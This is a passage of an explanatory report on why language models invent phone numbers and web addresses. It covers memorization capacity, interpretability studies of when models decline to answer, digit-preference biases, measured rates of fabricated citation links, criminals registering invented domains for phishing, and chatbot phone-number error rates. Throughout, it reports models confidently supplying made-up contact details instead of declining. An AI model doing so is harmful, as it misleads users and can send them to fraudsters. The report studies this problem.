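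Memorization depends on a sequence's content as well as how often it is repeated. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, among sequences with the same moderate number of copies, sufficiently large models were less likely to memorize structurally complex ones, while small models tended to do the opposite. This seems to conflict with the result for random strings, but the two papers measure complexity differently and use different kinds of text. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) finds that memorization also depends on how redundant a passage's information is. It cites earlier evidence that models memorize nouns and numbers first, because these distinguish one passage from another. The 2025 survey reports especially strong memorization of named entities and web addresses, which are often single tokens in large vocabularies.

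Models rarely produce "memorized" text purely by copying it from storage. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, describes experiments in which researchers swapped internal states between models. The results suggest that memorization requires a fair amount of repetition, but more than half of the swaps that produced memorized tokens involved only components for general language modeling. A phone number with a predictable area code and a stored ending would similarly combine general prediction with memorization.

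### The cost of storing a billion phone numbers

There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit strings, so a random one contains log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33.2 bits of information. A billion of them contain 33.2 billion bits, which is about 4.2 gigabytes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the cost is:

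10⁹ × 33.2 / 3.6 ≈ 9.2 billion parameters

The estimate comes from models trained on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorizing. The researchers calculated how much space using the trained model to compress the data would save. They then increased the amount of data until this saving stopped growing, and treated the maximum as the model's capacity.

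The paper's main capacity measurements use tiny models, with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. Individual estimates range from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter. The average is 3.51 at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision adds little capacity.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from synthetic facts instead of random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach as Morris and colleagues but with random labels, and got about 0.8. The cost of a billion phone numbers changes accordingly:

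| Capacity estimate | Bits per parameter | All ten digits | Last seven digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 9.2 billion parameters | 6.5 billion |
| Estimate from synthetic facts | 2 | 17 billion | 12 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 42 billion | 29 billion |

The last column assumes that the model can infer the area code from the address, which leaves 23.3 bits to store.

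Recognizing unlisted shops takes extra storage. With 33.2 bits per shop, a system could return the right number for each of a billion listed shops, but it would also return a number for an unlisted one. Rejecting 99% of unlisted names would take at least log₂(100) more bits per shop, or about 6.6. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that adds 1.8 billion parameters.

These totals are small compared with the capacity of the largest models. A billion phone numbers would take up less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 4% at 0.8 bits. But the models in the experiment had nothing else to store and trained on the same data until they could hold no more. A commercial model has to fit phone numbers in with everything else it learns. In an example from Morris and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text could store 3.6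 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about one two-thousandth of the size of the text. They also found that when the data exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes less about individual passages and learns more general patterns.

The capacity calculation therefore gives a rough minimum and does not predict which numbers a model will store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

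### Why a model without the number still answers

A model with no stored number could decline to give one. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer a question or decline. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and mapped how they affect one another.

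Their main example is a name the model doesn't recognize. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with pickleball. But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of such a person.

In the second case, some features push the model towards naming a sport, while a group that Anthropic calls "can't answer" features pushes it towards declining. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

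The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interesting effects required changes that were large relative to the features' normal activity. Anthropic concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

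Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, regardless of the type of entity.

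The researchers then used steering, adding a feature's pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown entity" feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the "known entity" feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player. The "unknown entity" feature also weakened the model's attention to the name, and models use attention to retrieve facts linked to earlier words. In the Polish and English experiments of *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced it.

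### Known company, unknown number

These mechanisms respond to whether a model recognizes the entity, not to whether it has stored the fact a user wants. The Transformer Circuits Thread study traces one error to this difference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that question too.

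The same thing could happen with phone numbers. If a customer asks for the direct line of one branch of a national chain, recognizing the chain's name could suppress the model's default refusal even if the model has not stored the branch's number. The model should be more likely to decline a request for Harrow Lane Bakery's number, because the bakery's name is unfamiliar. On this account, the model is most likely to invent a number when asked for an obscure number at a famous company. This prediction is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested requests for phone numbers.

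*HalluHard* (2026) found that, for questions about the arts and research, models were more likely to abstain on completely invented items than on real but obscure ones. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models often acknowledged that an invented concept did not exist when asked directly, but supplied details when a question assumed that it existed. Someone who asks for a company's phone number similarly assumes that the company has one.

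In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared recognition with factual accuracy in four Polish models. Even in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but that model answered correctly in all five attempts for none of 42 famous athletes. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, did so for 19. More lenient marking raised these counts to 6 and 33. Of the four models' 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged.

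A model can therefore carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. Models vary a great deal in how often they do this. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested how well models recognize people and projects, found that some models often declined to answer about little-known names, while others never declined and always produced a confident biography.

How often a model invents an answer also varies with the type of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 15 kinds of question about invented entities. For each kind, they measured how well a single simple formula could turn a model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. The formula works well for the country where a landmark stands and less well for a company's chief executive.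 The better the formula worked, the more often models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

No simple formula turns a company's name into its phone number, so this result suggests that models should decline relatively often when asked for one. But Lu and colleagues found only a correlation, and they explain it by proposing that models invent answers when a plausible one is easy to produce. Plausible phone numbers are very easy to produce, so models might instead invent them often. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

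### Do these features really control abstention?

Experiments from 2026 support the finding that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, but cast doubt on whether the published features explain when models decline to answer.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%, confirming the original effect. Che and Li then set the "unknown entity" feature to a high value within the range it reaches on ordinary inputs, and abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature above that range raised abstention by 12 points.

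Che and Li also tested entities with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. When they copied the model's full internal state from the common name to the rare one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the "known entity" feature, accuracy didn't improve, so the information that helped was in the internal state but not in that single feature.

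Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They separated real from invented entities perfectly using Gemma 2 2B's internal activity, but the pattern that best revealed an invented entity was almost unrelated to the one that made the model decline to answer. Amplifying a feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. Their main set of questions had only 50 invented entities and 50 real ones, and many of the invented names were obviously made up.

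Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain the failure differently in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. In a typical model, components in the earlier layers create a tendency to answer. Later components push towards abstention but are often too weak to reverse it. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

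In Anthropic's account, a model declines by default unless recognizing a name suppresses that response, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe a tendency to answer that later signals fail to correct. Both could be right, because the studies used different models and different kinds of question. In both accounts, a model may answer even though it contains information that should lead it to decline. This shared point is more useful for explaining an invented phone number than the difference between the accounts. The evidence that recognizing a name leads a model to answer is much stronger for a few examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku than for models in general.

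### Favorite digits

When a model has no stored number and doesn't decline to give one, it probably favors some digits over others. Experiments with random numbers give some idea of how strong this bias can be. Ansari asked 18 open models, counting each size separately, for a random integer and calculated the exact probability of each answer instead of collecting samples. When the range was 1 to 10, the most probable answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of chat-trained models. When it was 1 to 100, the top answer was most often 42, but it varied much more between models.

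Chat training strengthened the preference for certain numbers in all 15 models that Ansari compared before and after it. Before this training, Gemma 3 4B spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers from 1 to 30. Afterwards, it gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 100% when Ansari began its reply with "Answer:". The trained models also nearly always avoided the lowest and highest numbers in the range and rarely chose multiples of ten.

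Different models favor different numbers. In Huang and Liu's tests with numbers from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79%, while the larger Qwen3-8B split almost all of its probability between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%). *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both favored 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. The preferences remained even at very high temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random.

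People also favor certain digits. Ansari cites surveys of 1,770 people in which 28.4% chose 7 when asked for a digit. Models may have learned some of their preferences from human choices, but this can't be the whole explanation, since chat training changes those preferences so much.

A similar bias could make one invented phone number recur. Suppose a model has stored none of the numbers for 1,000 shops in the same area, writes the same first six digits for all of them, and gives one digit a 50% probability at each of the last four positions. The most likely ending then has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so about 62 of the shops would get the same number. If all digits were equally likely, any particular ending would come up for about one shop in 10,000. If the repeated number were in service, its owner would get calls for dozens of unrelated businesses, much as the Spanish engineer did.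 A memorized number could have the same effect.

This calculation is hypothetical because these experiments used small ranges and asked for arbitrary numbers. A request for a shop's phone number gives the model a name, a place and a format, and these may change which numbers it tends to produce. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* leaves numbers longer than one token to future work.

Strong preferences also make asking the same question twice a less useful way to detect invented answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. A model that strongly prefers one number could give the same invented phone number every time.

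## How often web addresses are invented, and how to measure it

Among search-equipped models from 2024 and 2025, 3–13% of cited web addresses did not work and had no record in a web archive. In a similar test of three models from 2026, the share was below 2%. Models that give an address from memory seem to do much worse. These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

### The test and its weak points

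The first step is to collect the addresses, which Rao and colleagues did in two ways. For DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English, they used a script to extract every web address from the finished answers. For ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields, they took the addresses from the data that each company's search tool returned. The second method mostly collects pages that a search engine found, so it reveals little about what a model invents. Both methods skip answers that contain no address, so a model that declines nine questions and invents an address for the tenth would have an error rate of 100%.

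Next, a program requests each page and reads the status code. A code of 200 means success and 404 means the site has no such page. Rao and colleagues counted most error codes, timeouts and failed connections as not resolving, so a real page could fail the test if its site was slow or overloaded. The opposite error occurs when a site returns 200 for a missing page and shows an error message or its home page instead. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) deals with such silent failures, which can make an invented address look live.

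Blocked pages need separate treatment because many sites turn away automated visitors with the code 403, "forbidden". Depending on the model, 6.6–17.0% of the ExpertQA addresses returned this code, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues did not count these addresses as dead. *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links* (Deda, 2025) removed 403 responses from its data, while *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) counted them as failures. The same set of addresses would therefore get a different score under each study's method.

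Opening an address in a real browser often fails to show whether the page exists. Rao and colleagues used one to reopen 600 addresses that had given unclear replies, including 383 that had returned 403. Of those 383, 99.7% were on working sites, but 83.8% led to a paywall or another barrier. A publisher that blocks every automated request will also block a request for an invented page, so a working site does not prove that the page exists. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a crawler that obeyed websites' rules for automated visitors could retrieve only 58.3% of the 396,670 distinct addresses that ten search-equipped models had cited.

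The fourth step is to look for a copy of each dead page in the Wayback Machine, to separate stale addresses from invented ones. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. But the archive misses some real pages, and it sometimes holds copies of error pages, which can make an invented address look stale.

The last step is to classify each address as live, stale or probably invented, with a separate group for any the program could not check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 addresses, of which 900 load, 20 are blocked and 80 are dead. If the archive has copies of 50 of the dead ones, the other 30 count as probably invented, or 3% of the total.

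Researchers also differ on which errors should trigger the archive search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched the archive only after a 404 or a 410 (page removed by its owner) and classed other errors as unknown. Such choices can change which model looks better. In Rao and colleagues' main ExpertQA test, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's addresses and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not resolve. In a second experiment, which used a fifth of the questions and simpler rules for classifying addresses, the rates were 16.0% for GPT-5.1 and 4.9% for Claude.

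### Results for 13 models

Rao and colleagues published the most detailed results in April 2026. They covered ten models and research agents on DRBench and three models on ExpertQA. A research agent is a system that searches repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. The DRBench results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| Model | Addresses | Not resolving | Stale | Probably invented |
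|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% (1.7–4.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% (2.4–4.1) |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% (3.7–5.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% (3.8–5.9) |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) |
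| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% (4.7–10.5) |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% (6.0–11.4) |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% (6.2–11.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% (12.7–13.9) |

These ten rows add up to 23,269 addresses. The paper's total of 53,090 for DRBench seems to include systems that Rao and colleagues left out of the analysis. They excluded 13 of the 23 systems in the dataset. For three of the excluded systems, every address appeared to be invented, so the researchers suspected that those systems had not really searched the web. The range of 3–13% therefore applies only to the remaining ten systems.

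The two research agents together invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-equipped models. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its addresses, less than the search-equipped models' average. The combined rate therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than research agents in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of several retrieved addresses into a new one, and that OpenAI's may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

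Four OpenAI models gave about 109 dead addresses in total. The archive had no copies of them, so none counted as stale. It did have copies of about two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's research agent. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the four models wrote addresses without relying on search results. That is the most likely explanation, since chance could hardly produce such a difference, but a technical cause is also possible. For example, if the four models' addresses ended in a tracking tag, the archive might hold only the version without it.

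The ExpertQA test covered 168,021 addresses, of which 8.2% did not resolve. Rao and colleagues did not report how many of these were probably invented, so the test mainly measures how often search tools return dead links. The share that did not resolve was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Reddit limits automated requests, the researchers checked some of GPT-5.1's 15,273 Reddit addresses by hand and then counted them all as live. These made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses, and without them its rate would be 10.4%.

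The rate of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Differences between fields were larger for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, while Gemini's was 5.3% in healthcare and 10.2% in theology. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages often move or disappear as guidelines change. If so, much of the difference between fields comes from the websites and would affect an ordinary search engine too.

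### Is 3–13% a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their invention rates as conservative lower bounds, but several errors in their method raise the rates. They acknowledge in a footnote that gaps in the archive do this, and argue that other errors lower the rates by more, mainly because they didn't count blocked pages as dead. But they also argue that nearly all the blocked pages are real, and if so, leaving them out misses almost no invented addresses.

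The main test also counted failed connections as dead links. When the researchers reopened 65 such addresses in a browser, about half were on working sites. The test would have counted any of these as invented if they were missing from the archive.

A short calculation gives an idea of how much the gaps in the archive matter. If the archive holds copies of a share c of the real pages that have died, then the number of stale links is really the measured number divided by c, and:

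invented = not resolving − stale / c

With c = 100%, this gives the published rates. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of addresses did not resolve and 6.6% were stale, so its true invention rate would be about zero if c were 65%. At that value, the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall to about 0.4% and 0.5%. The rate for Gemini's research agent would still be 10.5%, and the rates for the four OpenAI models with no stale links would not change. The high rates in the table are therefore much more reliable than the low ones.

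Amani and colleagues' results suggest that gaps of this size are realistic. They studied conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated, and recorded whether each cited address came from the search tool or from the model itself. An address that a search engine returns almost certainly led to a page at some point. Yet the test classed 2.00% of the addresses that ChatGPT took from search results as invented, compared with 0.97% of those it supplied itself. The archive had copies of only 45% of the dead links from search results.

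The same thing happened in a controlled test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 6,790 addresses it cited had come from its search tool, but the test classed 121 of them (1.8%) as invented. Amani and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound, but the true number for this model may well be zero.

The 45% should not be applied directly to Rao and colleagues' data, because everyday chats involve more shops, trips and events than research reports do, and the archive may cover such pages less well. The archive had copies of 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, so c must be at least about 65% for that agent.

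Other errors make the published rates too low. An invented address counts as live if it loads, and as blocked if the site turns away all automated requests. Nobody has measured how often either happens. The 3–13% range is best read as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

### From 2025 to 2026

The worst results for search-equipped assistants come from an early 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, 154 of the citations in Grok 3's 200 answers led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's answers also cited invented or broken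 addresses, while the other six tools did so far less often.

The Tow Center's researchers already knew the right address, so they could catch errors that a simple check of whether a page loads would miss. Grok 2, for example, often linked to a newspaper's home page, which loads but does not contain the article. The test was limited because the researchers asked each question only once and few people use a chatbot to identify a quotation.

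Data on real visits gives much lower rates. *New Study* (Law, 2025) used visitor statistics from websites that run software from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Of the 8.3 million distinct addresses that people reached from ChatGPT, 1.01% led to a page whose title contained "404" or "not found". The rate was 0.58% for Claude, 0.31% for Perplexity, 0.21% for Gemini and 0.15% for Google Search. Law reports that assistants send people to missing pages 2.87 times as often as Google does, but this figure gives six assistants equal weight, however many links each supplied. If every address counts equally, the assistants' combined rate is 0.88%, nearly six times Google's.

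Google's rate of dead links is a useful baseline because an ordinary search engine lists pages it has visited and doesn't make up addresses, so nearly all its dead links come from pages that have moved or closed. Subtracting Google's rate from an assistant's gives a rough estimate of how often the assistant invents addresses, without relying on an archive.

Law also looked at cited addresses, whether or not anyone had clicked on them. The rate was 2.38% for ChatGPT, 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.84% for Google's top 20 results. But Law could check only the addresses that Ahrefs's crawler had recorded, about 65% of the total, and a page that never existed is less likely to be among them. Some invented addresses were easy to recognize. Visitors to Ahrefs's blog often arrived at addresses for a newsletter page and an article on internal links, which fit the blog's pattern but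 did not exist.

Deda's figures, published three months later, are lower. Of 145,463 addresses that ChatGPT cited, 1.22% returned a 404, compared with 0.65% for Google's ordinary results and 0.56% for the AI summaries above them. Deda works for SE Ranking, which also sells search marketing tools. The lower ChatGPT figure doesn't prove that ChatGPT improved in those three months, because the two studies used different questions and ways of checking. Deda also describes about 70 missing pages on SE Ranking's own site that ChatGPT had sent people to. Other websites had linked to around 20 of them, so an invented address can spread beyond the chat where it first appeared.

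Newer models mostly give working links. In a study published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, as did 97.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.1% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two open models had lower rates of working links, at 83.9% for OSS-120B and 80.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. The failures include blocked pages and pages that had closed, so the share of invented addresses must be smaller than the share of failed links.

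A working link often failed to support the claim next to it, and counting dead links would miss nearly all of these failures. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited page supported the claim in only 47.7% of cases. The best model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%. The researchers used language models to judge whether each page supported the claim, and reviewed 50–100 of these judgments by hand.

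Amani and colleagues' controlled test, published in September 2026, gives the lowest rates. They put the same 1,000 questions from real users to several models, which could decide for themselves whether to search:

| Model | Addresses cited | Classed as invented | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 534 | 1 (0.2%) | 62 (11.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 121 (1.8%) | 538 (7.9%) |
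| Grok-4.3 | 4,406 | 6 (0.1%) | 307 (7.0%) |

GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for only 140 of the questions and cited few addresses, so its true rate could still be about 1%. For all three models, the addresses that the program couldn't check far outnumber those it classed as invented. Grok-4.3, the newest of the three, came out in May 2026, and the test does not cover any models released since.

The improvement is probably real, even though no study has repeated the same test over time. These models took almost all their cited addresses from search results, so they had few chances to invent one. In the donated conversations, about 5% of the addresses ChatGPT cited did not come from its search results. Most of these were probably easy to guess, since they were mainly for Wikipedia pages, whose addresses follow the article titles.

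### Addresses from memory

Models without search give wrong addresses much more often. Feldman and colleagues tested 2,445 addresses in 2023 and found that every model from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gave substantially more wrong addresses than right ones. This was partly because the test was harsh. It counted any page that took more than two seconds to load as wrong and did not look for archived copies. Rao and colleagues cite a later study of medical questions in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time.

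Two security companies have since tested addresses for well-known brands. Both sell protection against fraudulent websites, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious.

The first, Netcraft, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using simple questions such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. Its July 2025 post, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports that the models gave 131 distinct hostnames, which belonged to 97 domains. (A domain is the part that someone registers, and a hostname can add a prefix such as "login".) The brands owned 64 of the domains (66%), 28 were unregistered, parked or without content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

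The resulting figure of 34% matches a share of the 97 domains, although Netcraft's post and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) both present it as a share of the 131 hostnames. It is also not the share of wrong answers, although the post says that the model was right two thirds of the time. If a model gives a bank's correct domain nine times and a wrong one once, only 10% of its answers are wrong, but half of the distinct domains are. Netcraft asked its questions over several rounds and doesn't report how often each domain came up, so a user's chance of getting a wrong one could be well below 34%.

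Netcraft also found that Perplexity, which searches the web, put a fake Wells Fargo login page at the top of an answer. That page existed, so its address was a planted identifier rather than an invented one. Search makes invention less likely, but it can lead a model to a fraudster's page.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a far larger test in 2026. It put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two unnamed small, inexpensive models from 2025. Of the 2.1 million distinct addresses in the answers, 37% did not exist. The rate was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. It was 43% when word choice was set to the most random of three levels, and 33–35% at the other two.

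These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed its questions to provoke invention. Some questions were worded as if a particular service existed, such as an administrator's dashboard for a postal service's online marketplace. The team also ignored answers without an address, so a model got no credit for declining to give one.

Some of Unit 42's counts are hard to reconcile. It classed about half of the nonexistent addresses as invented pages on real domains, 39.5% as invented subdomains (the prefixes in hostnames) and 10.8%, or about 87,630, as unregistered domains. But it also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains from the same data. Each address contains only one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses cannot contain 250,000. Unit 42 also says it tested addresses by looking them up in the domain name system, which can reveal a missing domain but not a missing page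 on a working one. The 37% figure is therefore less certain than readers might expect from a test of that size.

Neither company's rate can be compared with Rao and colleagues', because the three studies measured different things:

| Study | Task | What it counted | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Research questions, with search | Distinct addresses | Dead page with no archived copy | 3–13% |
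| Netcraft | Finding a brand's login page | Distinct domains | Domain that the brand does not own | 34% |
| Unit 42 | Questions designed to provoke invention | Distinct addresses | Address that does not exist | 37% |

Rao and colleagues would count an invented page on a bank's real website as a failure, but Netcraft would count it as a success because it checked only who owned the domain. If a model sent a customer to an unrelated company's working website, Netcraft would count a failure, while the other two studies would find that the address exists. The studies also used different models and questions, so the gap between 13% and 34% does not measure the benefit of search.

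### When criminals register an invented domain

Anyone can register an unused domain for a few dollars. If a model repeatedly gives the same invented domain as a bank's login page, a criminal can register it and put up a fake login page to catch customers who follow the model's answer. Unit 42 calls this "phantom squatting". Security filters may not block the page at first, because they rely largely on a domain's past behavior and a new domain has none.

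Unit 42 listed the unregistered domains that its two models had produced and watched for anyone registering them. It describes six cases in which criminals controlled a domain from the models' answers or the domain came under suspicion. The cases involved postal services, betting companies and banks. Criminals used one domain to collect payment details and another to distribute a malicious phone app. In five cases, the models had produced the domain 23–51 days before someone registered it.

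These cases do not prove that the criminals got the names from a language model. Many of the domains combined a brand with a word such as "login" or "business", which a person could easily think of. In the sixth case, a criminal registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on April 1, 2025, about 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. One of the two models did not come out until June 2025. Unit 42 sees this as a case of people and models arriving at the same name independently. In another case, the criminal used an AI coding assistant to build the fake site, but that does not show who or what chose its name.

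Criminals constantly register domains that resemble well-known brands, so a list of 250,000 plausible names would contain some of those domains by chance. Unit 42 does not report how many domains on its list criminals registered in total, or how often they registered equally plausible names that the models had not produced. Without those numbers to compare, we can't tell whether criminals are registering names because the models produce them.

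How the criminal chose the name makes no difference to the person who follows the link. Unit 42 found that 13,229 of the addresses its models gave, or about 0.6%, were already known to be malicious. Registration also affects the test researchers use to find invented addresses. They count an address as probably invented if it does not resolve and the archive has no copy, but as live once a criminal has registered the domain and put a page there.

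## How often phone numbers and postal addresses are wrong

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tested seven AI products for *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. By its own figures, the error rate could also be 7% or 73%, depending on which source counts as correct. Other researchers have asked chatbots about doctors, crisis lines and polling places, but most of them didn't measure whether a phone number or address was right.

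### Why a phone number is hard to check

A program can test a web address by loading it, but it has no comparable way to find out who owns a phone number, because no public register lists the owner of every number. Phone companies know their own customers but publish only some of those customers' numbers, and online directories often keep old entries. Calling the number is also a weak test in an area code where many numbers are in use, since a wrong number may ring too.

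Postal addresses are slightly easier to check than phone numbers because many postal services keep lists of valid addresses. These lists can show that an address exists, but not whether a particular business is located there.

Checking 1,000 numbers by calling them would take 50 hours at three minutes a call. Some calls reach a recorded menu that doesn't name the firm, and a call to an invented number may disturb a stranger.

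Large firms have several valid phone numbers. When Seer looked for the hotel company IHG's number, Google's AI summary gave one and another AI product gave a different one, taken from a consumer complaints site. IHG's own website lists several more, by country. Seer acknowledges that all of them may reach IHG.

A tester has to decide what counts as an error. A firm's own website is usually the best standard for checking a number, although it can be out of date. If a patient wants an appointment and the model gives the hospital's billing line, the number is no use to the patient, but the model didn't invent it, so it is best to count such numbers separately. National brands are convenient to test because they publish their numbers, but a model is more likely to have stored those numbers than a small shop's.

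Refusals matter too. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for the customer service numbers of 20 firms. The chatbot declines four times. It gives the customer service line ten times, a valid line for another department three times, and a number that belongs to someone else three times. The error rate depends on how the tester scores these answers:

| What counts as correct | Errors among the 16 numbers given | Errors among all 20 questions |
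|---|---|---|
| Only the customer service line | 6 (37.5%) | 6 (30%) |
| Any of the firm's own numbers | 3 (18.8%) | 3 (15%) |

Two testers could correctly report error rates of 37.5% and 15% from the same results if one counted only the numbers given and the other counted every request. The rate among numbers given is more useful to someone about to dial, because that person already has a number. But, as with web addresses, it can make a cautious chatbot look bad.

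### The test behind the 36% figure

Seer tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews with 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" If each product was asked each question once, there were 1,246 answers. The brands came from industries including finance, travel, healthcare, technology and retail. Banking was the largest group, with 30 brands and 338 queries, which must include a separate count for each product.

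The products gave a phone number 91% of the time. Perplexity and AI Mode gave one for 99% of questions and ChatGPT for 97%. When a product gave no number, it usually said it lacked current contact details, said the company had no phone support, or sent the user to the brand's website.

Seer then checked the numbers against three sources:

| Source | Numbers that matched | Numbers that did not |
|---|---|---|
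| The brand's Google Business Profile | 27% | 73% |
| The brand's customer service pages | 64% | 36% |
| The page that the AI product cited | 93% | 7% |

The 7% figure is the closest to a rate of fabrication because it counts phone numbers that were missing from the page cited for them. It could be too high, because an answer may cite several pages and take the number from only one of them, or too low, because the check leaves out answers with no citation. A number that does appear on the cited page may still be out of date or planted by a fraudster.

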